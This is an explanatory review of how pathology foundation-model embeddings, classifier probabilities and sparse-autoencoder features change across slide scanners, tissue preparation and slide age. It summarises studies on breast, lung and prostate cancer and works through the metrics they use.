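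Thiringer and colleagues tested whether embeddings can match scans of the same slide from different scanners. For each slide on one scanner, they found the nearest embedding among all 384 slides on another and counted how often it came from the same slide. Guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time. Between the Ocus20 and the Philips scanner, the encoder CONCHv1.5 matched 81.8% of slides and Phikon-v2 matched 25.8%. Between the two Hamamatsu scanners, every encoder matched almost every slide. Virchow's embeddings still formed slightly separate groups for these two scanners, even though their tiles look the same to the eye.

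Another test checked whether similarities between patients hold across scanners. If patient A's tumour resembles B's more than C's on one scanner, it should do so on another. The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of patients on each scanner, then correlated the results across scanners. H0-mini, a small encoder trained to be robust, preserved these relations best, and Virchow preserved them worst. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 did well on all of these tests. Both were trained partly on captioned images, including more than a million image-caption pairs for CONCH. The variety of those images or the text may have made the two models robust, but the experiment cannot show which.

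Virchow2 has a high PathoROB robustness index across hospitals, but here it is among the encoders whose neighbourhoods changed most from scanner to scanner. PathoROB tests broad classes, such as tumour and normal tissue, whereas Thiringer and colleagues compare only breast cancers with each other. These look far more alike, so a shift too small to confuse the broad classes can still change which patients are closest to each other. The results suggest that a high robustness index is weak evidence of robustness on tasks that depend on fine distinctions.

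All these results describe whole slides from one hospital and one kind of cancer. The researchers did not align the tiles across scanners, so averaging over a slide could hide a strong effect on a small region.

### The same ranking with different probabilities

Thiringer and colleagues then trained classifiers on breast cancer slides from TCGA and applied them to all five sets of scans. The five tasks were to predict oestrogen receptor, progesterone receptor and HER2 status, to distinguish grade 1 from grade 3, and to distinguish all three grades. They froze the encoders, combined the tile features with attention-based aggregation, and trained ten classifiers for each combination of encoder and task, each on a different random split.

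AUROC was largely similar across scanners. The clearest exception was grading, where most encoders did consistently worse on the Ocus20. It is the only one of the five scanners limited to 20× magnification, but it may differ in other ways too. A developer who looked only at AUROC could reasonably conclude that the scanner hardly matters.

The agreement between individual decisions was less reassuring. The researchers treated the five scanners as five raters and computed Fleiss' kappa,

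κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where observed agreement is the probability that two scans of the same slide receive the same class. If both classes are equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.85 means that two scans agree 92.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.4 means 70%. The actual values ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to about 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on oestrogen receptors. Kappa says nothing about accuracy, since a classifier that makes the same mistakes on every scanner scores 1.

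Decisions can change while AUROC stays the same because AUROC depends only on the order of the slides. A classifier first computes a logit, an unbounded score that is zero at a probability of 50%, and then turns it into a probability. Suppose a new scanner adds 0.5 to every logit:

| Slide | Probability, old scanner | Probability, new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 41% |
| B | 45% | 57% |
| C | 60% | 71% |
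| D | 80% | 87% |

The order and the AUROC are the same, but slide B has crossed the 50% threshold, so its patient now has a positive result.

To look for such shifts, Thiringer and colleagues plotted each slide's probability on one scanner against its probability on another and fitted a smooth curve. If the scanner made no difference, the curve would follow the diagonal. It did for the two Hamamatsu machines, but the curves for most other pairs deviated systematically, and training the classifier did not remove these deviations. H0-mini had preserved the relations between patients well, but the probabilities predicted from its features were not stable across scanners.

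They describe the result as a loss of calibration. Strictly, a classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the slides it gives a 70% probability are positive. Comparing two scanners does not test this directly. But if the average probability differs between two scans of the same slides, at most one of the averages can match the true share of positive slides. A hospital would need known diagnoses to find out which one, if either, does. It might also need a different threshold for each scanner.

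### The coefficient of variation

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, condense the disagreement into one number. They scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines at 40× magnification and repeated one machine, the GT450, at 20×. They then trained classifiers to predict from H&E slides whether a tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR, and tested them on 224 of the specimens. Their coefficient of variation is

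CoV = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m / |μ_m|,

where M is the number of specimens, and μ_m and σ_m are the mean and standard deviation of specimen m's logits across the scanners. A lower value means closer agreement.

In a hypothetical example, three scanners each scan the same two specimens. The first specimen has logits of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.0 and a population standard deviation of 0.163, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.16. The second has logits of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Its standard deviation is the same, but its mean is only 0.3, so the ratio is 0.54. The CoV is the average of the two ratios, 0.35. In probabilities, the first specimen ranges from 69% to 77% and the second from 52% to 62%.

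The measure thus gives most weight to specimens with predicted probabilities near 50%. This is partly desirable, because a new scanner is most likely to push those cases across the threshold. But it can also let a single specimen distort the average. A specimen with logits of −0.20, 0.00 and 0.23 has a mean of 0.01 and a ratio of almost 18, enough to dominate the average of dozens of others. A CoV of 0.4 therefore does not mean that the typical prediction changes by 40%.

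Before any correction, Carloni and colleagues obtained these results:

| Encoder | AUROC for EGFR | CoV across six scanners | CoV across two magnifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.117 |
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.158 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.116 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.125 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.174 |

Changing the scanner had roughly two and a half to three and a half times the effect of changing the magnification. Six values naturally spread more than two, but that explains only part of the gap. The last step of the system matters as well. These classifiers simply average the tile embeddings, and when the researchers replaced the average with attention-based aggregation, the CoV for H-Optimus-0 fell from 0.324 to 0.251. With another aggregator, SlotMIL, it rose to 0.338. So an encoder does not have a fixed sensitivity to the scanner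 that carries over to every product built on it. (Carloni and colleagues also propose a training method, ScanGen, that lowers the CoV.)

UMAP plots can mislead about how much scanners affect an encoder. In Carloni and colleagues' plots, slides clustered by scanner for every encoder except UNI, but UNI's CoV is in the middle of the five.

A likely explanation is that UMAP mainly preserves which slides are neighbours. If different patients are usually ten units apart and a scanner moves each slide by one unit, each patient's scans stay together and the colours on the map mix. But the classifier multiplies the embedding by its own weights, so a one-unit shift in a direction with large weights can change the prediction more than a ten-unit shift in a direction with weights near zero. The plot also included only four of the seven sets of scans, to reduce clutter. A paired measurement like the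 one by Thiringer and colleagues, which put UNI near the bottom for cosine distance, does not depend on how the map is drawn.

Outlines of tissue also depend on the scanner. Ryu and colleagues trained a network to mark cancer, the connective tissue around it and background, and compared its outlines of the same SCORPION region between scanners. They measured agreement with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Without any colour changes during training, the average over the ten pairs of scanners was 0.85, and the worst pair scored 0.76. When learned features are counted only within tumour, the scanner can therefore alter the counts by changing which tiles are marked as tumour, even if the features themselves don't change.

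### Does every tile move in the same direction?

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, offer some evidence for a pure shift, in which a scanner adds the same vector δ to every embedding. They took 225 colorectal cancer tiles with the same stain from PLISM and plotted their H-Optimus-0 embeddings separately for each of the seven scanners. The clouds of points had similar shapes and differed mostly in position.

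This evidence is suggestive but limited, because the plots show only two dimensions out of 1,536 and come from one encoder, one stain and one kind of tissue. Thiringer and colleagues found that for many encoders the average distance between patients changes with the scanner. Adding δ to every embedding doesn't change straight-line distances but can change cosine distances, so their result is compatible with a pure shift but doesn't confirm one.

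Filiot and colleagues also ran a difficult matching test on SCORPION. They cut every region into 16 tiles and tested whether each tile's embedding was closer to those of its other scans than to that of any other tile, including neighbouring tiles from the same scanner, which look nearly identical. They scored this by mean average precision, which is 1 if the correct scans always rank first. H-Optimus-0 reached about 0.91, and good matching emerged only in the last few layers of the network. They infer that adjusting the finished embeddings could undo only part of the shift.

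A laboratory that monitors individual features could estimate how each one will move from a few paired slides of any tissue, provided the shift is the same for every tissue. If the shift depends on the tissue, the laboratory would have to rescan examples of each kind it cares about, and rare gland forms would be the hardest to cover.

### When the preparation changes too

The scanner may account for much of the site signature in some encoders. Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2 embeddings of the Camelyon lymph node tiles, which come from five Dutch centres. Tiles from the three centres that used the same scanner model, a 3DHistech P250, formed a single cluster. Tiles from the other two centres, one with a Hamamatsu scanner and one with a Philips, each formed a separate cluster. If staining were the main cause, the first three centres should have separated too, unless they happened to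 stain alike. The pattern is only a strong hint, though, because the patients and hospitals also differed.

Preparation is harder to vary in a controlled way, because nobody can cut the same section twice. In their thyroid experiment, Shah and colleagues also found that thicker sections had more contrast and less complex texture within the nuclei. An encoder that responds to nuclear texture, as a grading model may well do, could therefore respond to the thickness set on the microtome.

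Witte and colleagues vary preparation on a larger scale. Their archive contains small round samples of prostate tissue from 17,700 men who had their prostates removed. After filtering for image quality and follow-up, 24,588 images remain, in six sets that differ in tissue preparation and digitisation, including one with thin sections and one with thick sections. The researchers train classifiers on two of the sets, ScanA and ScanB, and hold back the other four as unfamiliar conditions. In a conference abstract, Witte reports fine-tuning six foundation models on prostate images from several such conditions to predict relapse. Larger models generally did better, but robustness depended on both the model and the condition, so one ranking of models would not suit every laboratory.

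Such differences also matter when a developer moves from surgical specimens to biopsies. In *Deep learning-based prostate cancer risk prediction on electronic health records*, Fuhlert trained a model on time to relapse instead of pathologists' grades, and concludes that the approach also works on biopsies, but only with appropriate robustness measures. This result concerns the final risk prediction and doesn't show which features changed.

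In *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict prognosis from one batch of slides, then tested it on a second batch prepared from the same tissue blocks at another time. The network failed on the second batch, even with stain normalisation. Because the blocks were the same, a change in the patients cannot explain the failure. The new sections and the new round of staining both could, but they changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

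## What changes in slides and features over the years?

Any collection of pathology slides changes along three timelines, and studies of change over time often confuse them. The table lists what changes along each timeline and which comparison isolates it.

| Clock | What changes | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the glass slide at scanning | Dyes fade or yellow, coverslips loosen, dirt collects | The same slide on an unchanged scanner, years apart |
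| Year of collection and processing | Protocols, reagents, patients, grading rules | Slides from different years, each scanned when new on the same equipment |
| Time since the model went into use | Scanners, scanner software, file handling | The same slides before and after each upgrade |

A slide's age is the date of scanning minus the date of preparation. If a hospital scans its whole archive in 2017, a slide from 1999 is 18 years old and a slide from 2014 is three. The older slide was also prepared under older protocols. Since the year of preparation determines a slide's age in this archive, no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of the two.

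In routine use, by contrast, a department that scans its slides within days always scans them when they are nearly new, while the calendar date and the time since the model's introduction advance together. Faded dye should therefore have little effect on the monitoring of new cases, unless the baseline slides came from an archive. In that case, new slides would differ from the baseline on the first day, before anything at the hospital had changed.

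### Fading and storage

The two dyes in H&E don't fade equally. In an experiment described in *Color restoration based on digital pathology image* (2023), researchers exposed stained sections to light in eight cycles and scanned them after each one. Eosin faded markedly in the first cycle, so the cytoplasm and the material between cells lost much of their pink. The nuclei changed little and only gradually turned pale.

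A slide's colour depends on how it was stored as well as on its age. *Developing the eHistology Atlas* (2015) describes sections more than 20 years old that had largely kept their colour when stored in the dark. The few that had noticeably faded were at the edges of the slide or coverslip. Colour can also change within months. *Image processing in digital pathology* (2017) reports that slides had yellowed when rescanned seven months later, though the stain's intensity had changed little. Those slides had immunohistochemical stains, which use antibodies to mark particular proteins, so H&E slides may change differently.

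Fading is unlikely to shift every embedding by the same vector δ. If eosin fades first, a tile of pink connective tissue loses more colour than a tile packed with nuclei. A learned feature could then become rarer in one tissue while staying as common as before in another.

### The same slides, scanned again

Shaker, Sardana and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis is adversely affected*, rescanned colorectal cancer slides from 2012–2014 that the laboratory had first scanned within a month of processing the tissue. Software developed on 20 more recent slides outlined the tumour in both scans. The tumour area in the new scan was within 10% of the original for only 18 of 68 slides, and was generally smaller. The total tissue area was similar for 56 slides, and the percentage of tissue that was tumour was similar for 54.

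These figures look inconsistent, because the percentage is the tumour area divided by the tissue area. They would be consistent if "similar" meant within ten percentage points for the last figure. A tumour that shrinks from 15% of the tissue to 10% has lost a third of its area but only five percentage points. The lost area matters more when counting learned features within tumour.

The experiment holds the year of preparation fixed while the slide ages, which is the right design for studying storage. But Shaker and colleagues don't give the date of the rescan, so their results can't give a yearly rate of change. They also don't report a pair of same-day scans, which would show how much the outlines vary without ageing. Servicing or new software could also have altered the scanner between scans.

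Shaker and colleagues also cut and stained new sections from 31 of the stored wax blocks. Only three had a tumour area within 10% of the original. They suspect that old blocks take up too much eosin, but the new sections also contain different tissue and were stained separately. Of the new sections, 45% had folds, wrinkles or cutting ridges, and 32% had holes. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the change, with less tumour on the new sections in one passage and much more in another. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of block age.

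### An archive and a new cohort

The ProMPT study of prostate cancer assembled almost 4,000 slides between 2001 and 2018 and digitised them retrospectively. *Automated quality assessment of large digitised histology cohorts by artificial intelligence* (Haghighat, Browning and colleagues, 2022) compared 107 of these slides with 91 biopsy slides from 2019, which the same institution had scanned when they were new. Pathologists judged 9% of the ProMPT sample and 2% of the 2019 slides unusable for diagnosis.

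That is about ten slides compared with two, so a few borderline judgements could explain much of the gap. The rating was subjective, and a slide counted as usable only if all three pathologists agreed. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may understate the quality.

Poor focus seems to have been the main problem, and staining faults were also more common in the archive. Haghighat and colleagues attribute the difference to slide age, because they expect preparation at one institution to have varied little. This is plausible, since loose coverslips, bubbles and dirt can all spoil the focus. But the archive covers 18 years of preparation, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of a slide's age from the effect of the year it was prepared.

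The staining faults in ProMPT mostly involved a loss of colour detail in the nuclei, whereas light mainly removed eosin in the fading experiment. Exposing slides to a lamp, or using software that simply makes new images paler, may therefore imitate archived slides poorly.

Discarding unusable slides can also bias a study of features over time. A laboratory will probably discard more of its old slides than its new ones, so a feature that is common on badly preserved tissue could appear to have been rare in earlier years.

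### Seventeen years of prostate biopsies

*Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) tested a grading model called GleasonAI on 10,366 biopsy cores that hospitals collected from 1,028 Swedish patients between 1998 and 2015. GleasonAI's developers trained its encoder and classifier together on prostate biopsies instead of using a frozen foundation model.

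Grading guidelines had changed during those years, so pathologists graded the old slides again under the 2014 rules. Otherwise, the model could have disagreed with an old diagnosis merely because the rules had changed. One pathologist's grades served as the reference. With benign cores counted as grade 0 and cancers as grades 1 to 5, Ji and colleagues measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa,

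QWK = 1 − Σ_ij (i − j)² O_ij / Σ_ij (i − j)² E_ij,

where O_ij is the share of cores that receive grade i from the pathologist and grade j from the model, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. An error of three grades counts nine times as much as an error of one.

Kappa depends on the mix of grades, and clearly benign cores are easier to grade than cancers on the border between two grades. Ji and colleagues therefore resampled the cores so that each period had a similar distribution of grades, with about 30% of cores malignant.

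| Collected | Cores | QWK, all cores (95% interval) | QWK, malignant cores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | 2,334 | 0.83 (0.81–0.86) | 0.66 |
| 2001–2005 | 2,797 | 0.86 (0.84–0.88) | 0.70 |
| 2005–2008 | 1,755 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) | 0.69 |
| 2008–2012 | 1,595 | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) | 0.64 |
| 2012–2015 | 387 | 0.87 (0.81–0.92) | 0.73 |

Agreement was slightly higher for the newest cores than for the oldest, but the intervals overlap and the newest group is small. Malignant cores showed no steady trend. To rule out differences between regions, Ji and colleagues repeated the analysis with cores from Malmö alone. Agreement there was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86 for three successive five-year periods, so it was not lowest for the oldest cores.

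These results cover only slides that had survived well enough to grade. The researchers selected 1,000 patients for ProMort II, one of the two studies that supplied the slides, but only 747 had a scanned biopsy with at least one cancerous core of sufficient quality. The results also don't cover changes after an AI model goes into use, because the researchers scanned every slide on the same type of scanner and tested one fixed version of GleasonAI.

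In an exploratory comparison, Ji and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on frozen embeddings from UNI and Virchow2. Both systems performed about as well as GleasonAI on recent slides but agreed less with the pathologist on older ones. The embeddings of old and new slides with the same grade probably differ in ways that affect the classifier. Less reliable reference grades on faded slides are an unlikely explanation, because they would have lowered GleasonAI's agreement too.

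The cause of that difference is unknown. The slides were scanned between 2015 and 2018, so those from 1998 were about 17 to 20 years old and those from 2015 were at most three. Faded dyes and older protocols would both produce a decline with slide age. Ji and colleagues suggest that training the encoder for the task may have made GleasonAI less sensitive to either.

### Why stable grades do not imply stable features

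A grade contains much less information than the features behind it, and many combinations of features lead to the same grade. Suppose a model adds up three activations and assigns a high grade if the total is above 4:

| Slide | Cribriform glands | Fused glands | Dark nuclei | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | High |
| Old, similar tumour | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | High |

Both slides get the same grade, but a pathologist who asks for the strongest feature sees "cribriform glands" for one and "fused glands" for the other. Even if nothing compensated for the weaker cribriform feature and the total fell from 5 to 4.1, the grade would stay the same.

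GleasonAI also takes a majority vote among ten models. If all ten agree on a new slide, four of them could switch to another grade on an old slide without changing the result. Kappa then pools the remaining errors over hundreds or thousands of cores, so a model that grades some new cores too high and a similar number of old cores too low can have the same kappa in both periods.

The ProMort results support using GleasonAI's grades on well-preserved old slides, but they don't show whether any particular feature stayed equally common or kept its meaning.

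### Following preparation and features over time

Staining changes from day to day as well as from year to year. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* cites an experiment by Gray and colleagues, who stained the same tissue repeatedly. The ratio of haematoxylin to eosin differed by 0.47% on average between slides stained on the same day and by 8.32% between slides stained on different days. In the five-day staining test by Dunn and colleagues, the difference between days was significant on only one of the three machines. A researcher who compared one week in 2015 with one week in 2020 could mistake day-to-day variation for a long-term trend.

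Tracking a stain over a longer period requires the same material each time. *Digital immunohistochemistry platform for the staining variation monitoring* (Laurinaviciene, Plancoulaine and colleagues, 2014) describes a system for routine tests of Ki67, a protein that marks dividing cells. The system measures the stain on consecutive sections from a block with ten samples of breast cancer. This removes nearly all the variation between patients, but Dunn and colleagues point out that a control block runs out after a few hundred sections and that its replacement may stain differently.

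The closest evidence on learned features comes from Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*. They trained networks to distinguish melanoma slides that the same institute had prepared two calendar years apart. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two years. Guessing would score 50%.

| Institute | Years compared | Balanced accuracy |
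|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg | 2015 and 2017 | 56.1% |
| Heidelberg | 2016 and 2018 | 63.2% |
| Kiel | 2014 and 2016 | 82.0% |
| Kiel | 2015 and 2017 | 83.5% |
| Kiel | 2016 and 2018 | 56.7% |

Schmitt and colleagues can't separate slide ageing from changes in preparation, but they note that ageing is presumably gradual, whereas a new staining protocol takes effect abruptly. The Kiel results look more like an abrupt change. In the table, slides from 2014 can be distinguished from those from 2016, and 2015 from 2017, but not 2016 from 2018. A single change between the 2015 and 2016 slides would produce this pattern, whereas steady fading should make each two-year gap about equally easy to recognise. This reading is tentative because some test sets may have had as few as ten slides per year, and the patients may also have changed.

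The year was much harder to identify than the institute or scanner, which similar networks identified with balanced accuracies of 97.9% and 100%. As with hospitals, accuracy at recognising the year doesn't show which features changed.

A limited search found no study that tracks the prevalence of individual learned features across calendar years or follows a scanner through successive upgrades and software versions. A hospital that has scanned its slides soon after making them for several years could fill part of this gap. It could run one frozen encoder and sparse autoencoder on all the stored images and calculate each feature's prevalence by month. Slide age at scanning would stay constant, and the hospital could check any sudden jump in prevalence against the laboratory's records of new reagents, protocols and scanner software. It would still need paired rescans whenever it changed its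 scanner.

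## Do named features keep their frequency and meaning elsewhere?

A named feature can change in frequency or meaning on slides from another hospital or scanner. Counting how often the feature exceeds a threshold is enough to detect a change in frequency, but detecting a change in meaning requires someone who knows what the tissue is, usually a pathologist who has outlined it.

### Features for cells and features for blur

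*Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues at the company PathAI, 2024) describes the first sparse autoencoder for a pathology foundation model. Some of its features tracked the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes (two kinds of immune cell) in an image. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs had no such features. Other features of the autoencoder responded to blur, ink, staining or tissue folds, so it had at least partly separated biology from technical variation.

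A revised version from 2025, *Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model*, is more cautious and acknowledges that not every feature represents a single concept. In *Histoscope*, a study of another encoder, pathologists judged that 82% of the features they reviewed did. The revised version also reports that the encoder becomes robust to scanner type in its later layers, which fits what Filiot and colleagues found in H-Optimus-0.

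Le and colleagues tested transfer on slides from CPTAC, another public archive of tumours, and report that the cell features generalise to it. This is evidence that the features kept their meaning, but a correlation with cell counts is weak evidence about frequency. Suppose three tiles at one hospital contain 2, 4 and 6 plasma cells and the feature's activations are 1, 2 and 3. At another hospital, three tiles with the same counts give activations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The correlation is perfect at both hospitals, but if the feature is counted as present above a threshold of 0.9, its prevalence falls from 100% of tiles at the first to 67% at the second.

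Later researchers built on these features. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined a sparse dictionary with experts' interpretations to produce spatial descriptions of tissue.

### Giving 69 features their names

Zafeiriou and colleagues named their 69 features by training the autoencoder in two stages. They first trained an ordinary autoencoder on 4,048 biopsies from Radboud, a Dutch hospital, then continued training it on 812 small round samples of prostate tissue. Three pathologists had outlined nine gland forms on each sample.

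For each gland form, a small added layer predicts what share of the three pathologists marked that form at a given position. Each feature has its own gate into this layer, which training can open or close, and a penalty on open gates closes those not needed for the prediction. A feature is named after a form if its gate for that form ends up above 0.5. Three forms were too rare to model reliably. Of the other six, cribriform glands have 24 features, poorly formed and fused glands 17, well-formed glands 16, cords of cells 15, solid groups 12, and comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside a tumour gland) 5. These add up to more than 69 because some features belong to several forms.

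Some feature names are more reliable than others. Zafeiriou and colleagues checked the names using a measure called lift on samples held out of training. If pathologists mark 10% of all positions as cribriform, but 32% when each position is weighted by a feature's activation, the lift is 3.2. Lift was highest for the named pattern in 20 of the 24 cribriform features, but in only 3 of the 12 features for solid groups and 1 of the 5 for comedonecrosis. Solid groups, comedonecrosis and cords often occur together in the pathologists' outlines, so the training had little basis for telling them apart. A feature shown to a pathologist as "comedonecrosis" may therefore respond more to another pattern, even before any drift.

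The system locates a gland form by adding up the scaled activations of that form's named features at every position. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested the resulting cribriform map on image patches from another hospital, whose cribriform labels they had not used in training. The AUROC was 0.849 for all patches and 0.789 for patches of Gleason pattern 4 alone, where the task is to tell cribriform glands from other forms of the same pattern. A network trained on the same labels but using the embeddings directly scored 0.822 and 0.746. The name "cribriform" thus seems to have kept much of its meaning, although the test included only 21 patients and the 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.849 runs from 0.723 to 0.984.

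Tamura, Zhang and colleagues, in *Patch-level phenotype identification via weakly supervised neuron selection in sparse autoencoders*, used a single feature to mark tumour. They recorded each feature's highest activation on every slide and chose the feature for which this value differed most significantly between slides with and without cancer. Its overlap with outlined tumour, measured by the Dice score, was 0.64 for prostate biopsies from Radboud and 0.51 for those from the Karolinska Institute. The lower score does not show that the feature lost its meaning at Karolinska, because Tamura and colleagues divided each hospital's slides into training and test sets separately and did not carry one hospital's feature over to the other. The outlines also differ, since only Karolinska's include connective tissue in the cancer regions.

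### Does the grade depend on the named features?

A feature can have an accurate name and still play no part in the model's decision. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested this by feature removal. Their grading network, an ensemble of five networks, reads all 2,048 features and can assign Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5 to each position. They set the named features for one pattern to zero and counted how many positions still received that pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each with the same number of features and a similar frequency of activation. These are the results for 100 test slides from Radboud:

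| Named features removed | Number | Change in positions given that pattern | Change with 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 3 (well-formed glands) | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| Pattern 4 (cribriform, poorly formed and fused glands) | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| Pattern 5 (cords, solid groups, comedonecrosis) | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The named set had the largest effect of the 21 sets in every row. If named features were no different from unnamed ones, this would happen by chance about 5% of the time in a given row, but the gaps are far too wide for chance to be a plausible explanation. The comparison may still favour the named features, because an unnamed feature can be just as frequent but active mainly in connective tissue, where removing it would hardly affect the count of tumour patterns. Random sets that were as active on tumour as the named set would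 have been a harder test.

Nearly half of the pattern 4 positions kept their label without any named pattern 4 features. The network must therefore also use unnamed features to identify pattern 4, so a pathologist can't conclude that the model had no basis for the grade just because no cribriform or fused-gland feature is active.

Removing the features for well-formed glands also raised the number of positions given pattern 4 by 52% across all 506 test slides. The network apparently assigns a higher pattern when evidence for pattern 3 is missing. A scanner that only weakened these features could therefore push grades upwards. But all the removal results come from the hospital that supplied the training slides, so they don't show whether the network relies on its named features to the same degree elsewhere.

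### The same biopsies on three scanners

Zafeiriou and colleagues also used a public set of 339 prostate biopsies from 185 patients, each scanned on Leica, Grundium and Hamamatsu scanners. They could grade 323 of the biopsies from all three scans. The Hamamatsu scans of the other 16 yielded only tissue fragments too small to grade. The last column below gives the quadratic weighted kappa between the grades from each scanner and those from the Leica scans of the same biopsies.

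| Scanner | Active features per position | Reconstruction error | Activation share of named features, tumour | Activation share, other tissue | Agreement with Leica grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | 46.7 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.04 | – |
| Grundium | 50.8 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.872 |
| Hamamatsu | 48.7 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.741 |

The activation share on tumour was almost a fifth lower on Hamamatsu scans than on Leica scans. The grades' agreement with the first pathologist also fell, from 0.804 on Leica scans to 0.660 on Hamamatsu scans, and their agreement with the second fell from 0.746 to 0.634. The same slides were scanned on both scanners, so differences between patients or stains cannot explain the change.

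The activation share could have fallen because the named features weakened or because the others grew stronger. Also, "tumour" here means the positions that the grading network classified as tumour, and that selection can change with the scanner. Suppose ten positions are truly tumour, five with a share of 0.50 and five with a share of 0.30, so the median is 0.40. If a new scanner lowers every share by 0.10 and the network stops classifying the weaker five as tumour, the median of the remaining positions is still 0.40. False alarms in benign tissue could lower the median even if the features on real tumour stayed the same. Using the tumour outline from one scan for all three would remove this selection problem.

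Reconstruction error did not indicate which scans had poor grades. It is the squared length of the difference between the original embedding and its reconstruction, divided by the squared length of the original. The error was lowest on the Hamamatsu scans, which had the worst grades, and highest on the Grundium scans, whose grades agreed well with Leica's.

Reconstruction error may stay the same when activation shifts from one familiar feature to another, because it measures only what the dictionary fails to reproduce. Suppose the dictionary has "cribriform" and "pale stain" directions at right angles to each other. At one position, their activations are 4 and 3 respectively on the old scanner, and 3 and 4 on the new one. The autoencoder can reconstruct both embeddings equally well, but the cribriform feature's share of the activation has fallen from 57% to 43%. A rise in error can still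 show that an image contains something unfamiliar.

Zafeiriou and colleagues suspect that the loss on Hamamatsu scans arises in the encoder, before the sparse autoencoder. A comparable network that read the embeddings directly was also affected. They compared how well each network detected cancer, pattern 4 and pattern 5 on Hamamatsu and Leica scans. In 24 comparisons, the AUROC on Hamamatsu scans stayed within 0.03 of the Leica value 7 times for the network that used sparse features and 4 times for the one that used embeddings.

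The choice of layer may have contributed. Zafeiriou and colleagues took their embeddings from the 18th of 24 layers of the encoder UNI2-h. If UNI2-h becomes robust to scanners only near the end, as H-Optimus-0 does, a dictionary trained on a middle layer would be more affected by the scanner than one trained on the last layer. Training a second dictionary on the last layer and comparing activation shares on the same scans would test this.

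### Looking for the features that reveal the scanner

Witte and colleagues started with the technical shift instead of the gland forms. Their 8,141 registered image pairs show the same prostate tissue on an Aperio scanner (ScanA) and a 3DHistech scanner (ScanB). The Aperio scanned at 40× and the 3DHistech at 80×, so the comparison includes any effect of magnification that remained after the researchers reduced the images to 5×.

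The researchers averaged each of the 3,840 learned features over all tiles of an image. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the scanners apart, which gave each feature a positive weight if it pointed to the 3DHistech and a negative weight if it pointed to the Aperio. They ranked the features by these weights and masked the highest-ranked ones by setting them to zero. They then trained another linear classifier on Aperio images to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, and tested it on all six sets of images.

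A feature can have a large weight even if the scanner changes it little, because its contribution to recognising the scanner is its weight times the change in its activation. A feature with a weight of 2 whose activation changes by 0.01 contributes 0.02, while one with a weight of 0.1 whose activation changes by 5 contributes 0.5. The classifier can also split weight among features that carry the same information. The ranking therefore measures how the classifier separates the two scanners, and a paired comparison of each feature's activation between the two scanners would measure drift more directly.

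The images that most strongly activated the scanner features often showed similar or even identical tissue on both scanners, though some features also responded to empty background. A feature can respond to the same structure on both machines and still indicate which one was used, because it is more strongly active on one of them. Calling it just a "tissue feature" or a "scanner feature" would therefore be misleading. The features that mattered most for predicting relapse tended to have small scanner weights, and Witte and colleagues conclude that relapse and scanner information are partly separated.

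### What masking achieved

The table shows the AUROC for predicting relapse. "Plain embedding" is a classifier without a sparse autoencoder, and the last two columns show results after masking the features with the highest positive weights.

| Test images | Difference from the training images | Plain embedding | All features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScanA | None | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
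| ScanB | Scanner | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Second region | Another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| Thin | 1 µm sections instead of 2.5 µm | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Thick | 10 µm sections | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Long staining | 40 minutes in haematoxylin instead of 4, and 10 in eosin instead of 1⅓ | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

Masking features brings only small gains. On ScanA and ScanB, masking 256 features raised the AUROC by 0.002 and 0.003, about as much as the results varied between training runs. On the four unfamiliar sets, masking 3,500 features gave an average AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.609 with all features and 0.614 with the plain embedding.

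Most of the advantage over the plain embedding comes from the second region, where the preparation and scanner were the same as in training and only the part of the prostate differed. Without that set, the average gain for the three changes in preparation is 0.002. On thin sections, masking recovered part of what the sparse autoencoder had lost, but the plain embedding was still clearly better, by almost 0.02. These sections were 1 µm thick, which is outside the usual range, so this shortfall may not occur with routine sections.

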